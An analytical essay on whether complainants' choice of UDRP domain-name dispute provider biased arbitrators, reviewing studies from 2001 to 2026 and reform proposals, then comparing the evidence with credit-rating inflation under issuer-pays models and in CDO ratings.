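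The comparison between one panelist and three is less convincing, because respondents decide whether to pay for the larger panel. *How To Select UDRP Panelists*, a lawyer's guide for people involved in such cases, says that those who pay often have a very strong defence. They may also have a more valuable name to protect. Excluding defaults doesn't correct for these differences, because the remaining cases include both weak and strong defences. Three-member panels are also not a neutral benchmark, because respondents learned to nominate sympathetic law professors and complainants could nominate panelists of their own.

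Kesan and Gallo report Geist's figures for each provider separately. Complainants won:

| Provider | Before one panelist | Before three panelists |
|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 83% | 62% |
| The Forum | 86% | 49% |
| eResolution | 64% | 50% |

Complainants' win rates at the Forum and eResolution differed by 22 points when the provider chose the panelist, but were almost equal when the parties had a say. This is what one would expect if the Forum's ordinary appointments favoured complainants and eResolution's did not. The pattern doesn't extend to WIPO, where complainants kept an advantage before three panelists too, and eResolution can have had only a few three-member panels. Still, this pattern is better evidence than the overall fall from 83% to 60%, because strong defences should have lowered complainants' win rate at every provider, and would have had to lower it much more at the Forum to produce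 these figures.

### Did complainants want speed or a better chance of winning?

Complainants might also have chosen the quickest provider. Klerman's *Forum Selling and Domain-Name Disputes* compares the two explanations using data from the system's first 18 months, to June 2001. The figures in brackets show the change in each measure over that period, in percentage points or days.

| Provider | Market share | Won by complainants | Time to decide |
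|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 60.4% (+11.4) | 80.0% (−2.7) | 56 days (+19.8) |
| The Forum | 32.7% (−9.3) | 81.1% (+10.0) | 38 days (+2.9) |
| eResolution | 6.3% (−3.1) | 60.1% (−16.2) | 48 days (−0.5) |

WIPO was the only provider to gain market share, even though it was the slowest and became slower, so Klerman concludes that speed can't have been the key factor. eResolution became much less favourable to complainants and lost more than a third of its market share.

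Klerman's own explanation fits the Forum less well. The Forum was fast and became ten points more favourable to complainants, but it lost more of the market than eResolution did. In August 2000 WIPO raised its price for a single name by half, which briefly sent some business back to the Forum but didn't stop WIPO's rise. Complainants evidently valued something about WIPO that the table leaves out, most likely its international standing, since foreign complainants strongly preferred it. They may have used the win rate only to rule out a provider where they might well lose, then chosen between the other two on different grounds.

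Changes over time also help to separate catering from migration. eResolution became stricter as its clients left, so it looks like a strict assessor losing business rather than trying to win it back. The Forum's ten-point rise could be catering, but respondents were also defaulting more often. Among decided cases, the share of defaults rose from 40% in Mueller's first sample to 52% in the database he had built by July 2001. At the Forum's usual win rates, that increase would add about three and a half points without any change in its standards.

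In *The Market for Private Dispute Resolution Services*, Kesan and Gallo reach a different conclusion from Klerman. They used the same general type of regression as Mueller and found that the length of the procedure was "at least as important as bias" in the choice of provider. They argue that earlier researchers focused too much on bias. They also found that providers favoured particular countries, and that three-member panels were as efficient as single panelists.

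Mueller's regression had already shown a similar result. Dropping the length of the case weakened the model about three times as much as dropping the outcome (a chi-square of 57 against 18), and dropping the complainant's country weakened it most (83). The Forum and WIPO, which together had over 90% of the cases, were set apart by the Forum's quicker decisions. Only eResolution differed from the rest mainly in its outcomes. Speed can therefore matter a great deal across the whole market even if a low win rate drives complainants away from one provider.

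A trademark owner who chooses a provider for its speed may also improve its chance of winning. Mueller pointed out that a provider takes longer if it weighs more evidence and gives respondents more time to prepare. The Forum charged $100 to extend the deadline and $250 for an additional submission. Such fees discourage delay, but they fall hardest on first-time respondents who need more time.

Large companies with many cases had the best opportunity to learn how each provider ruled. *Success by Default* found that 98 companies had each filed at least four times and together accounted for 22% of all cases. None of the major complainants used eResolution. Microsoft and Yahoo took all of their cases to WIPO, Bloomberg and Hewlett-Packard took theirs to the Forum, and America Online used both. The absence of eResolution may reflect informed shopping, but it could also be chance, because large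 companies tended to pick one provider and stay with it. If each of the 15 largest had made a single choice, with a 6% chance of picking eResolution, there would have been a more than one-in-three chance that none of them picked it.

### The closure of eResolution

eResolution stopped accepting UDRP cases at the end of November 2001. *international domain news* (2001), a newsletter, reported that the company blamed a lack of business due to forum shopping and concerns about bias. In a statement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Domain name dispute body pulls out blaming WIPO*, eResolution said that ICANN's rules had created a "forum-shopping phenomenon" and criticised ICANN for approving a United Nations body as a competitor. eResolution closed altogether a few weeks later, and by March 2002 it was in bankruptcy court.

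A failing company has an incentive to blame the rules, and eResolution had other problems. Even in its better months, it can't have earned much from this work. In the summer of 2000, complainants filed about 300 cases a month across all providers. eResolution's 7% share was about 21 cases, worth some $16,000 at its basic fee before it paid its panelists. By October its share was 4% of a smaller total, and the number of new disputes kept falling as the boom in domain names ended.

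Some clients may have preferred WIPO for reasons unrelated to win rates. In a hostile post on ICANN's forum, *eResolution says ICANNs UDRP is Corrupt*, Anderson (2001) relayed eResolution's complaint that even the Canadian government had taken its business to WIPO, at much greater cost. The government might have trusted a United Nations agency more than a small private firm.

Even so, eResolution's closure removed the provider where complainants lost most often. Nearly all the remaining business was with two providers where they won about four times in five. Respondents would have had good reason to keep eResolution open, but they could not send it cases.

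### The defence of the system

The International Trademark Association, which represents trademark owners, published two replies to the critics in 2002. Kesan and Gallo summarise its objections to *Rough Justice*. The association said that Mueller had misunderstood how the UDRP worked, used inappropriate statistics to support the claim of bias, reviewed too few decisions, and failed to analyse how often losing parties challenged decisions in court. It also argued that disputes affected only a tiny fraction of domain names and that the policy discouraged cybersquatting.

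The points about deterrence and the small number of disputes have no bearing on whether complainants' power to choose made panelists lenient, because a policy can deter cybersquatters and still treat some honest people unfairly. Both points may well be right, and Mueller himself reported only one dispute for every 3,500 new registrations. Figures on court challenges would help only a little. Respondents who thought a UDRP defence too expensive were unlikely to start a lawsuit, so a low number of challenges would not show that they accepted the decisions.

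A much stronger objection is that Mueller and Geist both counted wins without checking whether the arbitrators' decisions were right. Caslon Analytics records this complaint from critics. If four-fifths of respondents were cybersquatters, complainants should win four-fifths of the time. A 2002 study by the Max Planck Institute in Germany concluded that the system was working satisfactorily, although it recommended adjustments on free speech and the burden of proof.

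Mueller read individual decisions and listed several he considered indefensible. One WIPO panelist found bodacious-tatas.com confusingly similar to a trademark of Tata & Sons, and another found guinness-beer-really-sucks.com confusingly similar to Guinness. Both decisions are hard to defend under the policy's wording, but Mueller chose them because they were bad, so we can't tell from them how common such mistakes were or whether eResolution made fewer. He thought the policy's wording was sound and that many WIPO and Forum panelists applied it conscientiously.

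None of these researchers had new panelists re-decide a random sample of each provider's cases without knowing the original result. So WIPO and the Forum may have been right in most of their cases, and eResolution may have turned away trademark owners who deserved to win. Complainants had the same reason to leave eResolution whether its rejections were right or wrong, because they didn't get the domain name in either case.

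## Does shopping for domain-name arbitrators persist, and why was the rule never changed?

Complainants could continue to choose the provider after eResolution closed, and they still can. WIPO and the Forum together received 89% of cases between 2013 and 2020, according to ICANN's *Revised Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) Status Report* (2022). Three smaller providers, based in Asia, the Czech Republic and Canada, now compete with them.

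The early studies covered a few thousand decisions at most. *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices*, published in February 2026 by Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, covers 90,153 disputes decided between December 1999 and August 2024. Because decisions have no standard format, the researchers trained a language model to extract details such as filing dates, panelists and lawyers. They used only decisions in English, about 91% of those they could read. The model made some mistakes, scoring 80 out of 100 at identifying the complainant's lawyer on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong names.

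### How lawyers choose a provider

Adjibi and colleagues studied the complainants' lawyers, who file far more often than most trademark owners, which gives them more chances to compare providers. The busiest firm, Nameshield, had handled 2,631 disputes, while the busiest complainant, the tobacco company Philip Morris, had filed 930. The researchers found 10,357 legal representatives and sorted them by the providers they had filed with.

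| Type of lawyer | Where they filed | Disputes | Disputes counted as likely shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalists | Always with one provider | 34,548 | 0 |
| One-timers | With one provider, except once | 4,806 | 0 |
| Switchers | With one provider, then only with another | 1,801 | 355 |
| Alternators | Back and forth between providers | 38,230 | 26,622 |

The last column adds up to 26,977 disputes, which is 34% of those with a lawyer and 30% of all the disputes in the study. The practice seems to have persisted beyond the early years. Among disputes settled after January 2020, the researchers again counted about a third as likely shopping.

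Of the 218 switchers, 62 (28%) counted as likely shoppers because they had lost the last case they filed before leaving. Complainants lost about 8% of decided cases from 2013 to 2020, so if losing had nothing to do with leaving, about 17 switchers would have left after a loss. Complainants lost more often in earlier years, but even at a loss rate of 20%, typical of 2000 and 2001, the expected number would be only about 44. Depending on the loss rate, a lawyer was between 1.6 and 4.6 times as likely to switch after a loss as after a win.

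This is good evidence that some lawyers abandon a provider that has just ruled against them. Most of the 62 lawyers left after their first defeat there. But together they handled only 355 disputes, less than 0.5% of disputes with a lawyer.

### How strong is the evidence on alternators?

Nearly all of the headline figure comes from the alternators, and the evidence about them is weaker. For each firm, Adjibi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the earliest 80% of its disputes to estimate how likely the firm was to send a particular dispute to each provider. The inputs were the number of domain names, the parties' locations, the number of panelists requested, how long each provider had taken over the firm's cases, and the firm's win rate with each provider in the previous quarter. When tested on the remaining disputes, the models usually predicted the firm's choice well.

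For each firm, they then measured whether the model gave a provider a higher probability when the firm had recently won more often there. The correlation was positive and statistically significant for 169 of the 291 alternators, and it averaged a moderate 0.35. The researchers counted every dispute that those 169 firms had handled as likely shopping.

But the past win rate is one of the model's inputs, so the model's estimates will partly follow it however the firm chose its providers. If the win rate were the only input, the estimated probabilities would rise or fall steadily with it, and the correlation would be close to +1 or −1 even if the firm had chosen by tossing a coin. The sign would be random, so about half of all firms would show a strong positive correlation. The other inputs weaken this effect but don't remove it.

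The actual share was 58%, more than luck would easily produce even in that extreme case. But the result is much less impressive than it would be if only two or three firms in a hundred could have passed the test by luck. Adjibi and colleagues don't report how many of the other 122 firms showed a significant *negative* correlation, which would be useful to know.

Habit could produce the same pattern. A firm that sent no cases to a provider last quarter may have no recent win rate there, and the researchers don't say how their model handles this. If it counts a missing win rate as zero, a provider the firm has just used will nearly always have a higher win rate than one it hasn't. Firms that tend to return out of habit to the provider they used last would then appear to be following their wins.

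The high accuracy of the predictions doesn't show that win rates influence the choice of provider either, because a firm that always sends its European clients to WIPO and its American clients to the Forum is easy to predict without knowing win rates. A better test would be to fit each model with and without the win rate and compare how accurately the two versions predict the last 20% of disputes.

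Even when a firm does follow its wins, many of its disputes would have gone to the same provider anyway, so 26,622 is too high a count. Adjibi and colleagues say only that shopping "may have affected" these disputes. But their method also misses some shopping. It classes a lawyer who picked the most favourable provider at the start and never left as a loyalist, and it doesn't count a one-timer who tried another provider, lost and went back. The true extent of shopping could therefore be well below a third of disputes or, less probably, above it.

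The researchers also left out the providers' marketing. WIPO and the Forum both send newsletters about recent cases, and some providers have held seminars for "trademark practitioners and potential filing parties". This is ordinary business promotion, but it shows that providers regard complainants as their customers.

### Why do the providers' win rates now look alike?

The main providers today have no gap in complainants' success rates like the early one between eResolution and its larger rivals. According to ICANN's status report, the rates for 2013 to 2020 were 75% at WIPO, 83% at the Forum, 78% at the Czech Arbitration Court and 84% at the Asian provider.

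Even the eight-point difference between WIPO and the Forum is probably an artefact. ICANN divided complainants' wins by all cases filed, including settled and withdrawn cases. In Adjibi and colleagues' data, about 19% of WIPO's cases ended without a published decision, compared with 10% of the Forum's. Removing those shares from ICANN's totals puts both providers' win rates at about 92%. This correction is rough because the two datasets cover different years, but it agrees with the overall win rate of about 92% that Adjibi and colleagues found for the same period.

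ICANN also reported that complainants' average success rate had fallen, from 82% in a 2006 analysis to 78%. The two averages can't be based on the same measure, because 82% is higher than the rate for any single provider in the 2006 analysis, where the highest was 74.5%. The success rate rose from 66% to 75% at WIPO and from 74.5% to 83% at the Forum.

The main providers are now so similar in how favourable they are that researchers can no longer detect shopping by checking whether the most favourable one gains the most business. Adjibi and colleagues mention several recent attempts to detect it, including a 2023 study by Cogburn, Ochieng and Wong that covered 23 years of decisions, and describe the results as inconclusive.

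The similarity could mean that bias has disappeared. Panelists now have 25 years of earlier decisions to follow, and WIPO publishes a summary of their agreed views, so similar cases should end in similar ways wherever the complainant files. Alternatively, all the providers may have become equally lenient, since none had anything to gain from being stricter than its rivals after eResolution closed. Comparing providers can't distinguish these possibilities, because it wouldn't detect leniency common to all of them.

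The rise in complainants' win rates since 2001 doesn't settle whether shopping persists. WIPO told ICANN in 2008 that respondents failed to answer in 70% of cases, compared with the 54% Geist had found across all providers. That increase alone would raise complainants' win rates to about 85% at WIPO and 89% at the Forum, if defended and undefended cases were still won at the rates Geist measured. The remaining few points could reflect more lenient panelists, a further rise in defaults since 2008 or more blatant abuse. Many abusive registrations now use misspelled famous names or support fraud and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords).

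Lawyers might shop even if every provider applied the same standard. A firm with a 92% chance of winning each case has only a 43% chance of winning ten in a row, so most such firms with ten cases in a quarter will lose at least one by chance. A firm that switched providers after each loss would not improve its chances. But a provider would still lose a client whenever it ruled against one, so it would have the same reason to be lenient as if the lawyers' choices were well informed.

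Panelists may have their own reasons to favour trademark owners. Adjibi and colleagues looked up the 20 busiest panelists at each provider and found 46 intellectual property lawyers, 18 of them at firms that also represented complainants. They found only eight complainants that had later hired the firm of a panelist who decided their case, on average three years afterwards, so panelists must rarely win clients through their rulings. A trademark lawyer could still benefit from decisions that make trademarks easier to enforce for clients in general, which this check would not detect.

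Outcomes still vary with the number of panelists. Before a single panelist, complainants win more than 70% of defended cases at every provider except the small Canadian one, where they win 63%. Before three panelists, they win fewer than half at most providers. As in the early data, much of this difference may come from the kinds of cases in which someone pays for a larger panel. Adjibi and colleagues think their figures support that explanation.

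Like the early researchers, Adjibi and colleagues did not check whether the decisions were right, so their study does not show that any were wrong. But they have published their dataset, which would make it easier for new panelists to re-decide a sample of cases.

### Proposals to change who chooses

Kesan and Gallo suggested assigning disputes to providers at random. A provider would then have no reason to please complainants, because its rulings would not affect how many cases it received. It would also have less reason to work quickly or keep its fees low, and complainants would pay different amounts depending on the draw. In ICANN's 2022 list of fees, a case about one name before one panelist cost $1,500 at WIPO and about $900 at the Czech court. ICANN also regards the choice of provider as a benefit, since complainants can look for one that suits their language and region.

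A lottery that gave every provider an equal share of cases would overwhelm the smallest ones. Each of the six providers operating in 2020 would have received about 1,045 cases, but the Canadian centre handled 31 that year and another provider, which has since left the market, handled none. A lottery weighted by capacity and limited to providers that work in the right language would avoid most of these problems. Nobody has tried one in the UDRP, and the experiments with assigned assessors come from other industries.

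Instead of the lottery, Adjibi and colleagues suggest that ICANN standardise the providers' rules, score their performance on fixed measures and send each dispute to the most suitable provider. Much would depend on the measures. Speed is easy to score, but a provider can save time by giving respondents less opportunity to argue.

Mueller proposed early on letting registrars, the companies that sell domain names, choose the provider for their customers. This would reverse the incentive to favor complainants, because a registrar's customers are potential respondents. Some registrars might pick whichever provider was easiest on cybersquatters, who are customers too. The pressure would be weaker than it is now if each registrar had to choose in advance for all its customers, most of whom will never face a complaint. The proposal would also be hard to apply in the roughly 2% of disputes where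 one respondent holds names at several registrars.

Geist wanted three panelists in every case, so that both sides would have a say in who decides. Adjibi and colleagues support the idea and found that larger panels take only about a week longer. Cost is a bigger obstacle. In a case about one name, WIPO charges $4,000 for three panelists, $2,500 more than for a single panelist, and somebody would have to pay the difference in thousands of uncontested disputes. Providers would also need far more of their panelists' time, and WIPO already appoints most panels late. When the respondent doesn't answer, only the complainant would nominate a panelist. Requiring three panelists only in defended cases would cost much less and avoid that imbalance.

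A cheaper way to involve both parties is for the provider to send them a list of panelists and let each side strike an equal number of names. One commenter on ICANN's report suggested something similar, giving the respondent a right to reject a single panelist.

Suppose that five panelists have a 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% chance of finding for the complainant. If each side strikes two, the panelist with the 85% chance remains. But if the respondent doesn't take part, the complainant strikes the two least likely to find in its favour, and its average chance with the remaining three is 90%. Because so many respondents default, strikes could make the system more favourable to complainants unless they applied only to defended cases. Lawyers who file every week would also know the panelists better than a respondent who has never seen the list, and the complainant would still choose the provider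 that writes it.

In 2018, the Internet Commerce Association (ICA), which represents people who invest in domain names, proposed that ICANN write one set of procedural rules for all providers and sign contracts with them to discourage the selection of biased panelists. ICANN's status report notes that contracts won't stop complainants from filing with the provider they prefer. But the contracts could reduce what complainants gain by choosing a provider, if ICANN used them to control how providers appoint panelists.

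### What came of the proposals

ICANN considered shopping in a 2013 report and decided that complainants could keep choosing their provider as long as providers followed the policy's standards. It has never completed a wider review. According to a briefing for governments, ICANN GAC's *Review of the Uniform Dispute Resolution Procedure (UDRP)*, ICANN's policy council, the GNSO Council, set up a two-part review of trademark protections in 2016 and left the UDRP for the second part. The first part, on newer procedures, took more than four years. In 2023 the council put off the second part for 18 months so that ICANN could carry out the recommendations from the first. It then extended the delay, most recently through its *Motion to Defer for a Further 6 Months the Next Steps* (2025). In February 2026, ICANN had still not implemented the first part's recommendations.

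Meanwhile, WIPO and the ICA held a review of their own. They assembled 16 specialists, consulted 28 more and received 80 public comments on a draft. Their final report, WIPO-ICA (2025), appeared in December 2025. It lists 23 subjects for possible reform, including free speech and deadlines for paying fees, but not the complainant's choice of provider.

The closest subject on the list is the appointment of panelists. The team considered automatically assigning cases to panelists in rotation. Some members liked this, but others wanted providers to keep matching panelists to cases by expertise, nationality and language. The team concluded that agreement would be difficult and recommended no particular rule. It also left open whether panelists should be allowed to represent parties in other UDRP cases. A ban might deprive the system of experienced people and would be hardest on small law firms.

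The report leaves out the choice of provider, even though it has a category for subjects on which the team thought consensus unlikely or change not worth the effort, so lack of agreement doesn't fully explain the omission. WIPO had an obvious interest in keeping the complainant's choice, because it receives more than half of all cases and an equal lottery would have taken most of them away. Seven of the 16 specialists were on the team as panelists, and only one as a domain-name registrant. There is no evidence that anyone kept the subject out of the report, and WIPO's partner had complained about shopping seven years earlier. But the team decided that reform should be based mainly on the experience of panelists, lawyers, parties and providers, and few people in those groups would gain from ending the complainant's choice.

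WIPO-ICA also argue that the system works. WIPO alone has handled almost 80,000 cases, and its panels have dismissed about 7,000 complaints, including some 500 in which they criticised the complainant or its lawyers for abusing the process. Nearly 100 country domains use the UDRP or a version of it. Most disputes involve obvious cybersquatting that the respondent doesn't defend, and losing parties very rarely go to court. The team accepted that panelists sometimes get cases wrong, but saw no need to rebuild the system.

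The ICA's agreement gives this argument some weight, because its members often have to defend their domain names. But they aren't typical respondents. A professional investor can afford a lawyer and a three-member panel, while most of the 67,071 respondents in Adjibi and colleagues' data appeared only once. The small number of court cases is still weak evidence of satisfaction, and the law in some countries may not even let a respondent challenge the decision.

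An appeals procedure would check the panelists better, and the whole team supported one in principle. Britain's domain registry, Nominet, already has one for .uk names. Parties appealed only 4 of its 237 decisions in 2024, and Nominet told the team that the possibility of an appeal discourages panelists from reaching the wrong result. If one appeals body served all UDRP providers, it could correct a provider that was more lenient than the rest. Appeals would do little for respondents who never answered the complaint. The team also mentioned that WIPO could manage the appeals body, which would put the largest provider in charge of reviewing its competitors' decisions as well as its own.

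ICANN's review had still not begun in June 2026. Philip Corwin, who co-chaired the first part and was the ICA's original lawyer, wrote in CircleID's *UDRP Review Is a Test of the MSM* that the council had not set a date or started revising the review's terms. (The MSM is the multistakeholder model, in which the groups affected by ICANN's rules make policy by consensus.) In April, the organiser of a session on the subject had tried to hold a panel discussion but could not find one registrar or registry representative willing to take part.

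Corwin gives several reasons for the reluctance. People remember how long the first part of the review took and how little it produced, they have other work to do, and trademark owners fear that the rest could weaken the UDRP. He thinks this fear is misplaced, because ICANN requires such broad agreement that a disruptive change has almost no chance of passing. The same requirement protects the complainant's right to choose the arbitration provider, since trademark owners would have to agree to give it up.

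## Did credit ratings become more generous when issuers chose and paid?

Nobody has re-decided a sample of domain-name cases, so researchers can only compare the providers with one another. Credit ratings allow a better test, because a borrower eventually repays or defaults. Two agencies often rate the same bond, and researchers can sometimes compare an agency's rating with the result of its own model.

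A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to default and how much its lenders would get back if it did. Standard & Poor's (S&P) uses letter grades from AAA, the safest, down to D, for a debt already in default. Moody's and Fitch, the other large agencies, use close equivalents. Most grades have plus and minus versions, and each step on the full scale is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or above are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk".

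Investors use ratings to judge thousands of bonds they have no time to study. Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that the capital rules favouring highly rated bonds apply to insurers as well as banks. Some investors are not allowed to hold junk bonds at all. A BBB− issuer can therefore lose many of its buyers if its rating falls one notch, to junk.

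### How issuers came to pay

John Moody published the first ratings in April 1909, in a printed volume that he sold to investors. No rule required anyone to use the ratings, but Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that they changed bond yields (the returns that investors demand) and narrowed the gap between well-informed and poorly informed investors.

One weakness of selling ratings to investors was that people who hadn't bought an agency's book could get the ratings from someone who had, as Financial History (2015) recounts, and by the early 1970s photocopying had become cheap. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in July 1974. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, created a category of recognised agencies whose ratings would count under its capital rules. Moody's, S&P and Fitch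 joined it immediately.

By 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount they borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500. The fee for a $500 million bond could therefore be as high as $212,500. S&P was also willing to negotiate other terms with issuers that used it often.

### What changed when S&P began charging issuers

For four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P started charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. They then rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed.

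The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up by a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. They used Moody's ratings as the benchmark, so a recession or new regulation that affected both agencies equally can't explain the rise. But their sample starts after Moody's had made the same switch, so it can't show whether Moody's had also become more generous in 1970.

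S&P might have raised its ratings because it knew more about the companies. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies consider a company's confidential information only if the company pays. An agency that had been cautious for lack of information could reasonably give higher ratings once it had more. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports this explanation, finding that agencies became better and quicker at predicting default after they adopted issuer-pays, relative to agencies that still charged investors.

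However, S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Weak companies had more to gain, but confidential information might also matter most for them, so their higher ratings could reflect either better information or more generosity. Better information explains the link with fees less easily, unless the companies that paid most also disclosed most. Charging issuers may well have both improved S&P's information and made it more generous.

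Research on later periods is less favourable to the issuer-pays model. Griffin and colleagues cite Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), who found issuer-paid ratings less accurate and less timely. They also cite Xia (2012), who found that S&P's corporate ratings improved when it faced competition from Egan-Jones, which charged investors. Competition seems to improve ratings when the competitor has to satisfy the people who rely on them.

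### Why a new competitor had opposite effects in two markets

Fitch also charged issuers. Mergers and its own expansion raised its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could test how S&P and Moody's responded to its growth between 1995 and 2006.

In industries and years where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, S&P's ratings of companies were 0.19 notches higher, or the equivalent of an extra notch for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time and allowed for changes in its accounts, the effect fell to an extra notch for about one company in nine. For individual bonds, it was about one bond in 17.

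S&P's ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch had a small share, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share. This matters more than the small rise in grades, because investors who know that all ratings are a little too high can allow for it, but they can't correct ratings that separate safe companies from risky ones poorly.

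Ratings shopping can't easily explain these results. S&P and Moody's rated almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, so a company could not avoid a bad rating by refusing to buy it. Companies seemed to turn to Fitch when S&P and Moody's had rated them low, but that would make the two agencies' ratings look lower where Fitch was active, and Becker and Milbourn found that they were higher.

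A more serious objection is that some feature of an industry might have both attracted Fitch and raised the ratings of companies in it. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question with this problem in mind in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* Becker and Milbourn had found no sign that Fitch grew faster where borrowing or profits were rising. They also found that companies' accounts predicted default as well as ever where Fitch had a large market share, so default hadn't become harder to foresee.

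The study also used Fitch's 1995 share of each industry to predict its later growth there, since Fitch tended to grow fastest where it had started smallest. This rules out unmeasured differences between industries only if the 1995 share had no connection with later ratings except through Fitch's growth, so such differences could still explain the result.

Competition had a better effect on the ratings of insurance companies. For decades, A.M. Best was practically the only agency that rated insurers' ability to pay claims. S&P entered the market in the late 1980s, and Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) studied the effects up to 2000 in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*. When both agencies rated the same insurer, S&P's rating was lower in 38.3% of cases and higher in 4.0%.

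From 1989 to 1998, the average insurer that requested an S&P rating had a 56% lower risk of default than the average insurer rated by A.M. Best. The two agencies' average ratings were about the same, so S&P applied a stricter standard for a similar rating. The comparison requires matching the agencies' different rating scales, but Doherty and colleagues got similar results when they matched them in other ways.

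The safest insurers in each A.M. Best grade had a good reason to pay for a second rating from a stricter agency. A.M. Best's grades were broad, so these insurers looked no better than the weakest in their grade, and a good rating from a tougher agency distinguished them from the others. Corporate customers cared about this, and their brokers often refused to recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rated below A−.

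The better insurers were more likely to approach S&P, but this can't explain its lower ratings, because insurers that expected to do well should have received higher ones. It is harder to rule out that S&P marked some insurers down because of problems it learned about in confidence, since Doherty and colleagues estimated default risk from public accounts. The lower ratings may therefore reflect better information, as well as or instead of stricter standards.

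The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Becker and Milbourn measured how established agencies reacted to a third competitor, while Doherty and colleagues mainly measured how strict a second agency, S&P, was when it entered the market. S&P also already had a strong reputation from rating bonds. By 2000, when S&P rated far more insurers, its clients were no longer significantly safer than A.M. Best's.

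### Ratings that went beyond the agency's model

The bank that arranges a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) divides the income from a pool of debts into slices, or tranches. Investors in the top tranche are paid first, so that tranche can earn an AAA rating even if many of the debts are mediocre. A generous rating agency can help the bank by letting it make the AAA tranche larger, so the bank can sell more of the CDO at a high price.

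Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the size of the AAA tranches that S&P approved in 916 CDOs with the size its own model implied. According to a 2009 draft by Griffin and Tang, AAA tranches made up on average 12.1 percentage points more of a deal than the model implied, and 84% of the adjustments were upward.

S&P's adjustments were largest for the deals with the worst model results, which made weak deals look much more like strong ones. In the worst fifth, 42.6% of the deal would have received AAA under the model, but S&P gave AAA to 69.4%. In the best fifth, S&P made almost no adjustment, and 85.3% of the deal received AAA.

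Neither the CDO manager's experience nor insurance and other investor protections explained the analysts' adjustments to the model's results. Deals with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later. This evidence is imperfect, because an agency that returns to its model will naturally reverse its largest adjustments, but it counts against the idea that the analysts knew of strengths in the deals that the model had missed.

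S&P also relaxed the standard its model was supposed to apply. More than 90% of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met only its default-rate standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB, eight notches lower, and been worth about $86 billion less if S&P had followed both its model and its standards.

Agencies often blamed the collapse of CDOs on a housing crash that hardly anyone had foreseen. That could explain why an agency's model was too optimistic, but not why the agency repeatedly rated CDOs more generously than the model implied.

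### Were bankers shopping, or were agencies catering?

Griffin and colleagues looked at whether the other agency's behaviour was the cause. In a sample of 2,790 CDOs, they had found that AAA tranches with two ratings performed worse than those with one, contrary to what we would expect if issuers were shopping among honest agencies. For 716 deals, they also had the assumptions that Moody's and S&P each used in their models.

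The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying debts were to default differed by an average of 30.3%, and their estimates of how correlated those defaults would be differed by 57.2%. These differences alone would have changed the size of the AAA tranche by about a tenth. Yet where both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, they agreed on AAA for 96.3% of the money.

Moody's and S&P reached agreement by having the stricter agency move toward the more lenient one. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P went 7% beyond what its own model allowed. In the opposite case, Moody's went 3.5% beyond its model. The agencies did not discuss their ratings with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other had said.

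Catering is a better explanation for CDOs than the possibility that both agencies moved in the same direction because they knew something neither model included. Adjustments by either agency predicted downgrades, and the agency that had originally thought a deal's debts riskier later downgraded it more. Catering still depends on shopping, because an agency has no reason to match a lenient rival unless the banker can go elsewhere.

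Shopping for ratings may have mattered more in other products. Griffin and colleagues cite Benmelech and Dlugosz, who found the opposite pattern in asset-backed securities, where those with only one rating had more downgrades.

Griffin and colleagues also describe earlier work by Griffin and Tang, which found that the S&P staff who rated new CDOs used more favourable assumptions than the S&P staff who monitored them after the sale. Only the first group had to satisfy a banker who could still take the deal to another agency.

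Rating agencies seem to have been especially generous to large clients. Griffin and colleagues report that He, Qian and Strahan found that large issuers of mortgage-backed securities received more favourable ratings and that their securities later performed worse. Neither better quality nor economies of scale in rating a familiar client can easily explain this pattern. Investors demanded higher yields from large issuers, so they had noticed some of the extra risk, but capital rules based on ratings would not reflect it.

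### How S&P won back clients it had lost

In July 2011 investors asked S&P how it had calculated a key measure for a $1.5 billion issue of commercial mortgage securities from Goldman Sachs. The issue was a "fusion" deal, which combines mortgages on large and small commercial properties. S&P discovered that it had used one method in its reports to investors and a different one in its ratings. It withdrew its preliminary ratings, the sale stalled, and no issuer hired S&P to rate a fusion deal for more than a year.

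*Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020) examines how S&P tried to return. In September 2012, S&P published new rating criteria, which some people in the market considered lenient, and it was hired again within weeks. The paper's 2016 draft covers 153 fusion deals, 32 of them rated by S&P, and compares S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave the same tranches.

Before the incident, S&P had agreed with the others on every tranche. Afterwards its ratings were about a tenth of a notch higher on average, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of a notch higher excluding tranches that every agency rated AAA. The difference was clear only in large deals and for issuers with a large share of the market. S&P's ratings did not change similarly for other commercial mortgage securities, where it had not lost its clients.

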